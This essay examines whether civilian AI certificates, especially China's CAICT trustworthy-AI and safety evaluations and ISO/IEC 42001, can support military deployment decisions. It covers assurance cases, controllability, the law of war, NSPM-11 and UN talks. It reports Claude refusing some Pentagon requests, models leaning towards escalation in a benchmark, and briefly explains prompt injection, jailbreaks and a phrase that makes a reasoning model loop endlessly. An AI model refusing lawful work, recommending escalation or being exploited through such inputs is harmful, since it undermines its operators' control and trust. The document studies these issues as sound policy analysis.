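# Can Civilian AI Certification Support Decisions to Deploy Military AI?

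## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a product, an organisation or a process meets stated requirements. It lets a buyer who cannot test a product rely on someone who has tested it. Regulators and buyers use certification for radio transmitters and food factories, among other things. Certifiers now also offer it for artificial intelligence (AI), covering single systems, such as a face-recognition product, and the companies that build them.

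In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (January 2022), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, touched on whether armed forces could rely on AI certificates. He wrote that as militaries build AI into more of what they do, governments want those systems to be robust, reliable and controllable, for the sake of international stability. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research and testing body under China's industry ministry, had issued its first "trustworthy AI" certificates, for face recognition, in November 2021. Sheehan judged these experiments "likely not game-ready" for such high-stakes deployment decisions.

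He made this judgement in one sentence of an article about Chinese regulation and offered no test data for it, though he gives his reasons in the rest of the article. He thought CAICT's work was still at an early stage, both technically and as regulation. He could imagine the certificates either speeding up research into how algorithms reach their results or becoming a way for a bureaucracy to collect rents. "Not ready" suggests that a more mature version would be good enough, but that depends on what a certifier actually does.

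### From a requirement to a certificate

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an image-recognition model to find vehicles in video from cameras on masts above city junctions. A traffic authority uses the model to count traffic, and an independent body has certified it for that use. An armed force now wants to run the same model on drone video to flag each vehicle to a targeting staff, the people who work out what the force should strike. The model would not choose or attack anything itself, but its flags would influence where the staff look. If it missed a vehicle or wrongly detected one, the error could contribute to a wrong strike.

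The traffic certificate began with a requirement. Suppose the model had to find at least 95 of every 100 vehicles in daylight video from a mast and raise no more than one false flag in ten minutes (the model and the figures are invented). A standards committee, a regulator or the owner of the certification scheme could have written this requirement. ISO/IEC 17000, a joint vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines "conformity assessment" as demonstrating that a thing meets specified requirements (ISO/IEC, 2020).

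A laboratory tests the model by running it on video of the stated kind, following a fixed procedure, and reports what the model found and what it missed. Someone at the certifier then evaluates the results by comparing the report with the requirement and checking whether the laboratory ran suitable tests and enough of them. Finally, the certifier decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the model meets the requirement and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. This decision covers only whether the model met the requirement, not whether anyone should use it.

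ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration when the supplier makes it, and certification only when a third party does. A third party is a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. The vocabulary has no special term for a statement by the user. A defence ministry that tests a model it means to buy is a user, so its conclusions about the model are not certification in this sense, however good its tests are.

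An accreditation body checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, BSI was the first certifier that UKAS accredited to certify organisations against the international standard for managing AI. After issuing a certificate, a certifier may repeat some of its assessment at intervals, a practice called surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirement.

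The user of a certificate is responsible for reading its scope. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot give the buyer confidence that the pot is electrically safe, even if the laboratory is excellent and the certifier is honest.

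People in AI are more used to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. Benchmarking ends with testing, which, as Carnahan and Phelps put it, "does not include an attestation". The laboratory reports a result, but nobody has yet vouched that it is good enough for any purpose. A developer can run a benchmark on its own model, choose which scores to publish, and never state a pass mark. But a score gives information that a pass-or-fail certificate omits. A traffic model that finds 95 vehicles in 100 and one that finds 99 get the same certificate if both pass. For an armed force, the test report behind the certificate may well be more useful than the certificate itself.

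### Certificates for models and certificates for companies

The traffic certificate is a product certificate. It covers one identified version of a system and is based on tests of that version. A company can also have its management system certified, which confirms that the system meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps define a management system as the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business to reach its objectives. For AI, the standard is ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor checks whether the company has policies for AI risk, follows them and can show that it does.

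The two are easy to confuse because a company with either can truthfully advertise itself as "certified for AI". AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from an industry group, explains that the auditor assesses the management system, and that the "organisation" may be a single department of a larger firm. A newly founded company may be able to get the certificate before it is fully in business, as long as its procedures exist and are coherent. One certifier, ERM CVS, tells customers in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* that the certificate does not guarantee specific AI performance outcomes. ERM CVS sells these certificates and has a commercial reason to promise more, so the disclaimer deserves some weight.

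The mismatch also appears in civilian law. The European Commission considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires. According to the AIQI Consortium, they differ because the standard is mainly about an organisation's practices, whereas the Act is about the safety of individual AI systems.

Bodies that certify products follow ISO/IEC 17065, while those that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, so a buyer can quickly tell the two kinds of certificate apart by checking which standard the certifier follows. ISO/IEC (2025) supplemented ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 because auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge. The *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* page of ANAB, a US accreditation body, lists that supplement among the requirements for certifiers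 seeking accreditation.

If the company behind the traffic model held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the armed force could reasonably infer that the company assesses risks and has a procedure for when the model fails. This is useful to know about a supplier, but the certificate does not measure how often the model misses a lorry on a dusty road.

### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, President Trump told US security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These are Sheehan's three adjectives plus a fourth, and Section 6 of the memorandum defines each. A system can have any one of these properties and lack another, although the words overlap in ordinary speech.

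Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A robust system maintains "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". The traffic model could be reliable without being robust. It might consistently find 95 of every 100 vehicles from its mast in daylight, the conditions in its requirement, but only 60 when it snows and white cars are hard to distinguish from the road.

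A model can also be robust without being reliable, because the definition of robustness doesn't require a high level of performance. Suppose another model finds 70 vehicles in 100 at noon, at dusk, in snow and from any height. It is robust because its performance hardly changes with conditions, but it is not reliable if the requirement is 95, since it always falls short.

Controllability is the ability of people to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". Suppose the targeting staff see each flag beside the picture that produced it, can delete a wrong flag, and can switch the model off. They have good control, but no setting will stop the model from flagging ambulances, because the company never trained it to tell an ambulance from a van. The model lacks steerability, the ability of people to "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue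 a given set of objectives".

So the company retrains the model, and it passes over ambulances as the staff wanted. The force puts it to work on a dozen drones at once, and it sends forty flags a minute to two analysts. They have shaped its behaviour successfully and can no longer check the results in time to correct them: the model is steerable and, in that set-up, not controllable. (Steerability is a slightly odd fit for an image model, which has little that anyone would call an objective. It fits AI agents better, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools and memory.)

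Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the US National Security Agency, explains the last two properties more plainly in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. A system should be steerable to the commander's intent, and controllable when it drifts. He calls the standard precise, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The standard seems less precise than he suggests, because none of the four definitions contains a number. Someone has to specify "as required", "given conditions" and "a level of performance" before a laboratory can test a system against the definitions, and a traffic authority and an armed force would specify them differently.

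### From the traffic certificate to the drone

Engineers use an assurance case to set out what such a test would have to show. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes its three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use. The evidence is what testers have observed of the system. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence from particular test conditions supports a claim about the system in the field. The paper covers AI agents and excludes classical machine learning, but it takes this structure from earlier work on assurance, and the structure suits an image model equally well.

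A force that makes claims without evidence has no basis for its confidence. If it has evidence but no claims, its data satisfies a procedure without helping anyone judge the system. Richard and colleagues worry most about a case that looks better than either of these, in which the claims are written and the test reports are on file, but nobody has examined the argument that connects them.

For the traffic authority, that argument is short because its claim concerns daylight video from a mast, which is what the laboratory tested the model on. The armed force needs to claim that the model will find the vehicles its targeting staff care about, from its drones, in the places where it expects to fight. The certificate is evidence for that claim, but the argument connecting the two is still missing.

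The length of that argument would depend on how closely the test resembled the mission. Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence comes from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at the points the testers sampled and with the measures they chose. It supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches operational reality, and here hardly any of them do. The laboratory tested a model on a large computer, but the force would have to shrink the model to run it on a drone. The mast was a few metres high, and the cars were not hidden under nets. The test clips showed buses at junctions, while the drone will see farm tracks and tree lines. The traffic scheme scored a vehicle as found regardless of what it was, but the targeting staff need to know whether a lorry is carrying soldiers or flour.

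Even if the model behaved identically in both places, its output would be less useful to the force. The requirement permits one false flag every ten minutes. At a junction where 100 vehicles pass in that time, about one flag in a hundred would be false, which would not matter to a traffic engineer. On a country track that sees one vehicle an hour, the same model would raise six false flags an hour, so about six of every seven flags would be false. The model would still meet its requirement in full. The staff may learn to ignore its flags or may keep trusting them, and it is hard to say which would be worse.

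A traffic certifier could not close this gap by doing the same job more carefully. A certificate can therefore be "not game-ready" in two ways. Its tests may be poor, which is roughly what Sheehan suspected of an effort in its infancy, and which time and work could fix. Or its tests may be good but support a claim that nobody in the armed force is making.

Even a complete assurance case would not settle whether to deploy a system. Richard and colleagues distinguish this decision from testing and evaluation. In their account, an authority usually outside the test organisation weighs the evaluators' judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. A commander whose exhausted analysts are watching twenty video feeds might sensibly accept a model that misses a third of the vehicles if the analysts alone miss half. Another commander, with time and rested analysts, might reject a model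 that had passed every test and evaluation. A certifier cannot make that decision for them because it depends on the mission and on what else the force has available.

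## Why do governments want military AI to be robust and controllable?

The one reason Sheehan gave for this demand was international stability, but governments have others. Officers want tools they can trust, military lawyers have to apply treaties, and the US government has spent much of 2026 in court over whether a supplier may limit what its model does in war. These reasons call for different evidence, so a test report that satisfies an army's lawyers may not reassure a rival state that fears an accidental war.

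### Accidents that look like attacks

A hypothetical case illustrates the stability argument. Two navies patrol a disputed strait, and one of them uses crewless boats that steer themselves. One night, the software on a boat misreads the lights of a fishing fleet and turns the boat sharply towards the other navy's destroyer. The destroyer's captain sees it approaching fast. He cannot inspect its software, and he cannot trust a radio message saying it has malfunctioned, because an attacker would say the same, so he sinks it. The remaining boats return fire automatically, the destroyer's defensive guns fire back, and within a minute people are dead in a battle that neither government ordered.

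A more robust boat would be less likely to make the turn. If the boat were controllable, its navy would have a chance to stop it, or to hold the other boats' fire, provided somebody was watching and had time. Neither property would help the captain believe the radio call. Rivals would need some way to check each other's systems for that.

Most of these steps have precedents, though not with modern AI. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Iran's leaders took the shooting for a deliberate act, as the argument predicts.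 But a state that misreads an accident in this way may then back down. Within weeks Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and some historians think that fear of America joining the war helped push it to do so.

The best precedent for the danger of speed comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by several per cent in minutes. The slide in the main futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices then recovered. Two navies facing each other in a strait have no outside system that can impose such a pause.

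Language models raise a further concern, which is that they may favour escalation. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) describes a benchmark that Callahan's employer, Scale AI, built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The researchers gave prominent models national-security scenarios written by experts and looked at what they recommended. The models often leaned towards escalation, and they were more likely to recommend it to the United States or Britain than to China, Russia or India. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and commanders can overrule a model's advice. Even so, robustness and controllability don't fully address the concern, because a model that recommends escalation in every scenario and stops when someone switches it off could have both.

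No known war has begun with a malfunctioning AI system. The stability argument links events that have happened separately, and its weight depends on the system. For anything connected to nuclear forces, even a small chance of the whole sequence is too high. Stability is a weaker reason to want robustness and control in the drone model that flags vehicles to a targeting staff, because a flag doesn't affect the other side until a person acts on it.

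### Commanders and trust

A commander who distrusts a system will not use it, and the money spent on it is wasted. Callahan, a former soldier, argues that military leaders need confidence that AI will operate lawfully, and that rigorous, continuous testing is the way to build it. His employer tests AI for defence customers and so stands to gain from this argument, but the point is hard to dispute.

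Soldiers can also trust a system too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software. The crews needed to know when the software was likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

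Callahan wants operators' trust in a system to match its performance, and he worries that they will go on relying on it after an enemy has learned to beat it. His remedy includes red teams, which try to make the system fail. Their findings would give operators a kind of user's guide to its weaknesses. If a test report showed that the drone model loses vehicles under trees, the analysts would know when to look for themselves, which they could not learn from a pass alone.

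### What the law requires

Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these duties already apply to autonomous weapons, even without a special treaty. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

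Each state does this review itself, by its own method, and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Callahan notes that US policy and military regulations require legal reviews of new systems. The drone model may not get a review, because it fires nothing and lawyers disagree about whether software that only helps people find targets is a "means or method of warfare".

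Robustness matters because a lawyer cannot sensibly approve a weapon if nobody can say what it will do. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) backs a draft ban on using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The case for controllability is, if anything, more direct. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which a force cannot do if it has no way to call its weapon back.

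The ICRC also gives an example of a problem that robustness would not solve. When an army borrows a civilian bus to move soldiers and later returns it to its ordinary passengers, the bus's legal status changes but its appearance does not. An image model could recognise the bus perfectly both times, but it would be right to flag it as a military target only while the army was using it. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

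Callahan is more hopeful about testing. Before anyone relied on a model, he would run it through thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He concedes that an accuracy score cannot measure proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. Instead, he would test whether a planning model consistently offers the option that achieves the aim with the least damage to, for example, a nearby school, and whether it recommends against a strike when the harm would be excessive. Testers can count how often a model picks the least damaging option. But experienced lawyers disagree about how many civilian deaths would be excessive in a strike on a given command post, so a benchmark on that point would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever wrote it.

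The law is still the firmest of these reasons, because it binds states now and does not depend on a forecast, but it does not set a threshold that a system must meet.

### Who can switch it off?

The assurance section of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement concerns control more than accuracy. A promise never to use a kill switch would not satisfy it, because it covers what a company could do, and a vendor that runs a model on its own computers can turn it off.

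As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year, but must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

The clause arose from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept all lawful uses. The talks failed, and in early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more commonly applied to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors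 then had to certify that they were not using Claude in military work.

The Pentagon complained that commanders could not be sure Claude would do a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece favourable to the department, says Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic had built a version for national-security work but kept its two limits. It replied that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that surveillance on such a scale threatens Americans' privacy. It also accused the government of punishing it for saying so.

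Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different statute. PJ Media explains that the law in the California case focuses on malicious conduct, while the one in the Washington case covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system. The Washington majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying she did not think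 Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what made the model unreliable. Anthropic argued that it would make mistakes in choosing targets, while the Pentagon's concern was that the model, or the company behind it, might refuse an order. A laboratory could produce evidence on Anthropic's claim by measuring error rates. It could also count refusals in the version it was given, but it could not test what the company will change next year.

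The government's worry seems reasonable insofar as an army should not discover a supplier's policy in the middle of an operation. But under the clause, a vendor that finds a dangerous fault after delivery now needs approval before it can materially change or withdraw the model. The clause also doesn't settle the underlying dispute. In Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen points out that nobody has resolved whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on use, and he would give the job to Congress. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies.

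### What states have promised

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference, calling for the technology to be safe, reliable and controllable. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have each produced a statement as well. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first, in The Hague in 2023. China did not back the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country backed the third, in A Coruña in February 2026.

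The UN process includes all the major military powers. A group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, worked for three years on elements of possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

| Text | Who supports it | Testing | Control | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's position paper (2021) | China | Better safety assessment of AI technology | Weapons stay under human control; people can suspend them at any time | No |
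| Political Declaration (2023) | The US and more than 50 other states, without China or Russia | Rigorous testing within defined uses and over the whole life cycle | People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña (2026) | 35 of the 85 countries present | Risk assessment and robust testing | Human responsibility and clear chains of command | No |
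| NSPM-11 (2026) | The US | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification | Monitoring and correction; no vendor able to disable or alter a system without approval | Yes, on US agencies |
| UN expert report (2026) | Consensus of the expert group | Measures to reduce risk over the life cycle | Human judgement and control, so as to comply with the law of war | No |

The UN group had trouble agreeing even on terms. Its July draft, as the ICRC describes it, called for testing in realistic and variable environments and for targeting functions that were adequately predictable and reliable. The chair presented a revision on 3 September. According to the automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms in the paragraph on understanding these weapons because they thought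 the terms were not agreed legal terms and had no shared interpretation. He added explanations in the hope of keeping the paragraph.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted a day later does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, but does not say which states sought each cut. If the United States wanted "reliability" removed, it did so three months after its own president had demanded reliability of American systems. A government may want reliable weapons without wanting other governments to hold it to a commitment on reliability. The adopted text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, as the chair told delegates in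 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

At the same meeting, Russia's delegate accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. China's delegate welcomed the report and supported continuing to develop rules within the convention, but gave no detail about what those rules should require. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate had already said that Türkiye interprets the text as creating no new obligations and not requiring constant or direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

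Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

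NSPM-11 is the only text in the table with legal force, and it binds only one government's agencies. It gives outsiders no rights enforceable in court, and a later president could revoke it, as Trump used it to revoke Biden's memorandum. Readers disagree about which way it moved American policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution and points to its language on testing. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses and required extra scrutiny for others, and that Trump's has no equivalent. Both are right about the part they describe, since the new memorandum clearly requires agencies to test but is much vaguer about what they must not do.

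"Control" also refers to different relationships in these texts. China's paper and the Political Declaration focus mainly on an operator's ability to stop a machine. In NSPM-11, the White House also stresses the chain of command, in which commanders answer for how their units use AI, and the state's control over its vendor. Suppose the analysts can switch off the drone model and a named commander decides where it flies, but the company can still send an overnight update that makes it flag tractors. The operators and the commander then have the control these texts describe for them, but the state lacks control over its vendor. The force could fix that by moving the model onto its own computers and locking the company out, but two analysts still could not check forty flags a minute. A certificate that describes a system as "controllable" would therefore need to specify who can control it.

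### The case for speed

Assurance takes time, and governments have reasons not to wait. In NSPM-11, the White House complains that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors kept building AI for war. At the UN, Russia's delegate argued that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to limit, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

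There is a serious humanitarian argument for deploying military AI quickly. Bloomberg News reported in June 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help prevent targeting errors, for instance by checking proposed targets against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. If such checks would prevent strikes on even a few schools, every month spent testing them would lead to deaths they could have prevented.

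That is a good reason to test the tool quickly, but not to skip the tests, because nobody knows whether it catches schools until somebody has tried it on some. A check that can only add a warning carries less risk than a model that nominates targets, so a force could reasonably deploy it on less evidence, as long as staff don't treat the absence of a warning as clearance.

The military version concerns speed. Bloomberg's report covered a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action, and envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own progress may require completely autonomous systems. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can engage incoming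 missiles automatically, because a crew has only seconds to react. Extending the same reasoning to targeting in general is a much bigger step, and a rival who reasons the same way will speed up too, as with the two navies in the strait.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It calls for ethical guidelines but leaves others to write them. The memorandum separately ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

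A system that acts first while a person watches could still meet NSPM-11's definition of controllability, which requires monitoring and corrective action but not prior approval. But it would need far stronger evidence of reliability, because an analyst who approves every action can make up for a model that is wrong one time in ten, while one who only monitors has to notice the error and stop it before it does harm. The less time he has to do that, the more safety depends on testing before deployment.

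## What do China's civilian certificates test?

In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, to ensure "the security, reliability, and controllability of artificial intelligence". China's diplomats used nearly the same words about military AI in their December 2021 UN paper. By then CAICT, the research and testing body under the industry ministry, had set up a testing service based on the civilian version of this wording.

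CAICT had been testing AI products for other organisations since 2018. In April 2021 it launched its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" and asked companies to submit products. Three months later it explained what it meant by "trustworthy" in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the online retailer JD. Xi's instruction appears in the first paragraph of the preface.

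Sheehan reviewed the white paper that August in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). The white paper's five characteristics of trustworthiness are "reliable and controllable", transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. He found that they almost exactly matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte. He thought the emphasis on testing was promising, but expected the first tests to be crude because the concepts were hard to define.

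Of the five, only "reliable and controllable" comes close to what an armed force would require of the drone model. A company could protect its data, explain its method and name a responsible manager even if its model kept failing to detect lorries.

The first certificates, for face recognition, followed in November 2021. They were part of a much broader programme described in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes. CAICT claimed on its registration page that 107 products and services from more than 60 companies were tested in 2021. Two of the programme's three categories, "product service testing" and "application maturity", seem mainly to have measured usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation. The third, "trustworthiness risk evaluation", dealt largely with content. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*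 concludes that the 2021 evaluations had limited relevance to safety.

The certificates can still be relevant to an army. A test of translation accuracy, for example, measures reliability, though narrowly. An intelligence officer who needs intercepted messages translated might learn more from it than from a test of whether the system's output is polite.

### How a company gets a certificate

The certification process starts when a company volunteers for assessment. In 2026, for example, CAICT invited makers of call-centre systems, knowledge bases and quality-inspection platforms to join its first assessments of "AI Marketing Customer Service Platform Capability". They had until 30 June to apply.

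The safety round works in much the same way. ChinAI, the newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the call for the first batch of 2026 in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests fall into five categories and cover very different products, including tests of the security of models that write code, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models, the safety of AI smartphones, and the use of AI agents to automate security work. A buyer therefore learns very little from the label "CAICT-certified" without knowing which test the product took.

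(The Chinese word in the name of the round, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. A certificate for *anquan* may concern accidents, attacks, or forbidden content.)

CAICT recruits many of these companies through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-sponsored body that CAICT leads. The alliance had more than 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies that did not specialise in AI. It also helps write the criteria. Its safety-governance committee and CAICT jointly produced the AI Safety Benchmark, launched in April 2024, and its working groups bring companies together with universities and government think tanks to discuss policy and standards. Under a pledge that the alliance drafted in 2019, companies agreed to help develop standards for making AI safe and controllable. A company can therefore help write rules and also apply for a test. Industry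 experts sit on standards committees in other countries too, because they know how the products work.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the most detail about the first round of the benchmark. CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight language models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's ChatGLM and Meta's Llama 2. (Meta presumably did not apply. Anyone can download Llama 2 and test it.) The questions came from a bank of about 400,000 in Chinese, which also covers images and video. They fell into 12 categories:

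- ethnic, religious and gender bias
- public order and morality, pornography and violence
- dangerous chemicals
- personal information, corporate secrets and intellectual property
- psychological pressure and "anti-human tendencies"

Each model received two scores. Its Responsibility Score was the share of questions it answered accurately and appropriately. Its Safety Score was the share it either answered that way or refused to answer, so the difference between the two scores is the share it refused.

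A model that answers 85 of 100 questions well, refuses 5 and answers 10 badly has a Safety Score of 90. A model that answers 60 well, refuses 30 and answers 10 badly has the same Safety Score, although it is far less useful and its Responsibility Score is 60. A model that refused everything would score 100 for safety and 0 for responsibility.

A higher Safety Score could count against a model that an armed force wanted to buy, because training a model to score well on questions about violence and dangerous chemicals may make it less willing to help an officer who has a lawful reason to ask. Refusing a question about explosives is often right for a civilian chatbot but may be a failure for a military planner's assistant. The Pentagon complained of this kind of failure in its dispute with Anthropic.

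By August 2024 CAICT had made the benchmark harder by adding attack methods such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material a model reads) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). These tests matter more to an armed force than most of the original 12 categories, because an enemy will try to plant instructions in documents that a military system reads. CAICT also began evaluating AI agents in April 2024, but it looked mostly at whether they could plan and use particular tools, and whether they were easy to work with.

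None of these question banks would help much with the drone model, because it doesn't answer questions. The face-recognition certificates are more relevant because they cover an image system, but finding a face at a gate is a different task from finding a lorry under trees.

### What the 2025 tests found

In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of the safety and security of 15 models that write code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT sorted the results into four grades.

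| Grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT rated 11 of the 15 as medium or high risk, which it would hardly have done if it were selling easy passes, as Sheehan feared a certifier might.

"Controllable risk" is apparently the best grade, as it comes before "low risk" on the scale. It describes how much risk the testers found, not whether people can control the model. A model with this grade could be running on a vendor's computers with no way for the user to stop it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also notes that Chinese policymakers often seem to use "controllable" to refer to the country's sovereign control over AI, rather than the technical safety of a system. The tester did not check whether people can control the model, but an English reader who saw "controllable" on a translated certificate could easily think it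 had.

CAICT discussed these results again in a November 2025 research report, and ChinAI highlights several others. CAICT and Ant Group, the payments company, tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content risk. A tester who read only the final answers could have missed this material.

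CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a 200% higher rate (three times as often) when testers tried to induce it. The increase shows that the model was not robust, whatever the starting rate, but a buyer would treat a rise from 1% to 3% very differently from a rise from 20% to 60%.

Researchers at Peking University found that R1 reasoned endlessly when given the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree". Random garbled characters could have the same effect. In a civilian chatbot this wastes electricity, but in a military system that summarises incoming reports, an enemy could use it to tie up the computer with one short message. A test that scored only the content of finished answers would not detect this fault.

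A separate set of tests measured hallucination, in which a model states false things as if they were true. All 15 models had hallucination rates above 10%. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* adds that the rates varied widely. Ding had worried that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking, because its May 2025 update covered only hallucination, but he withdrew that concern when he found the coding tests he had missed.

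These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but their grades are still useful evidence about the tests, which found faults that the vendors would not want to publicize.
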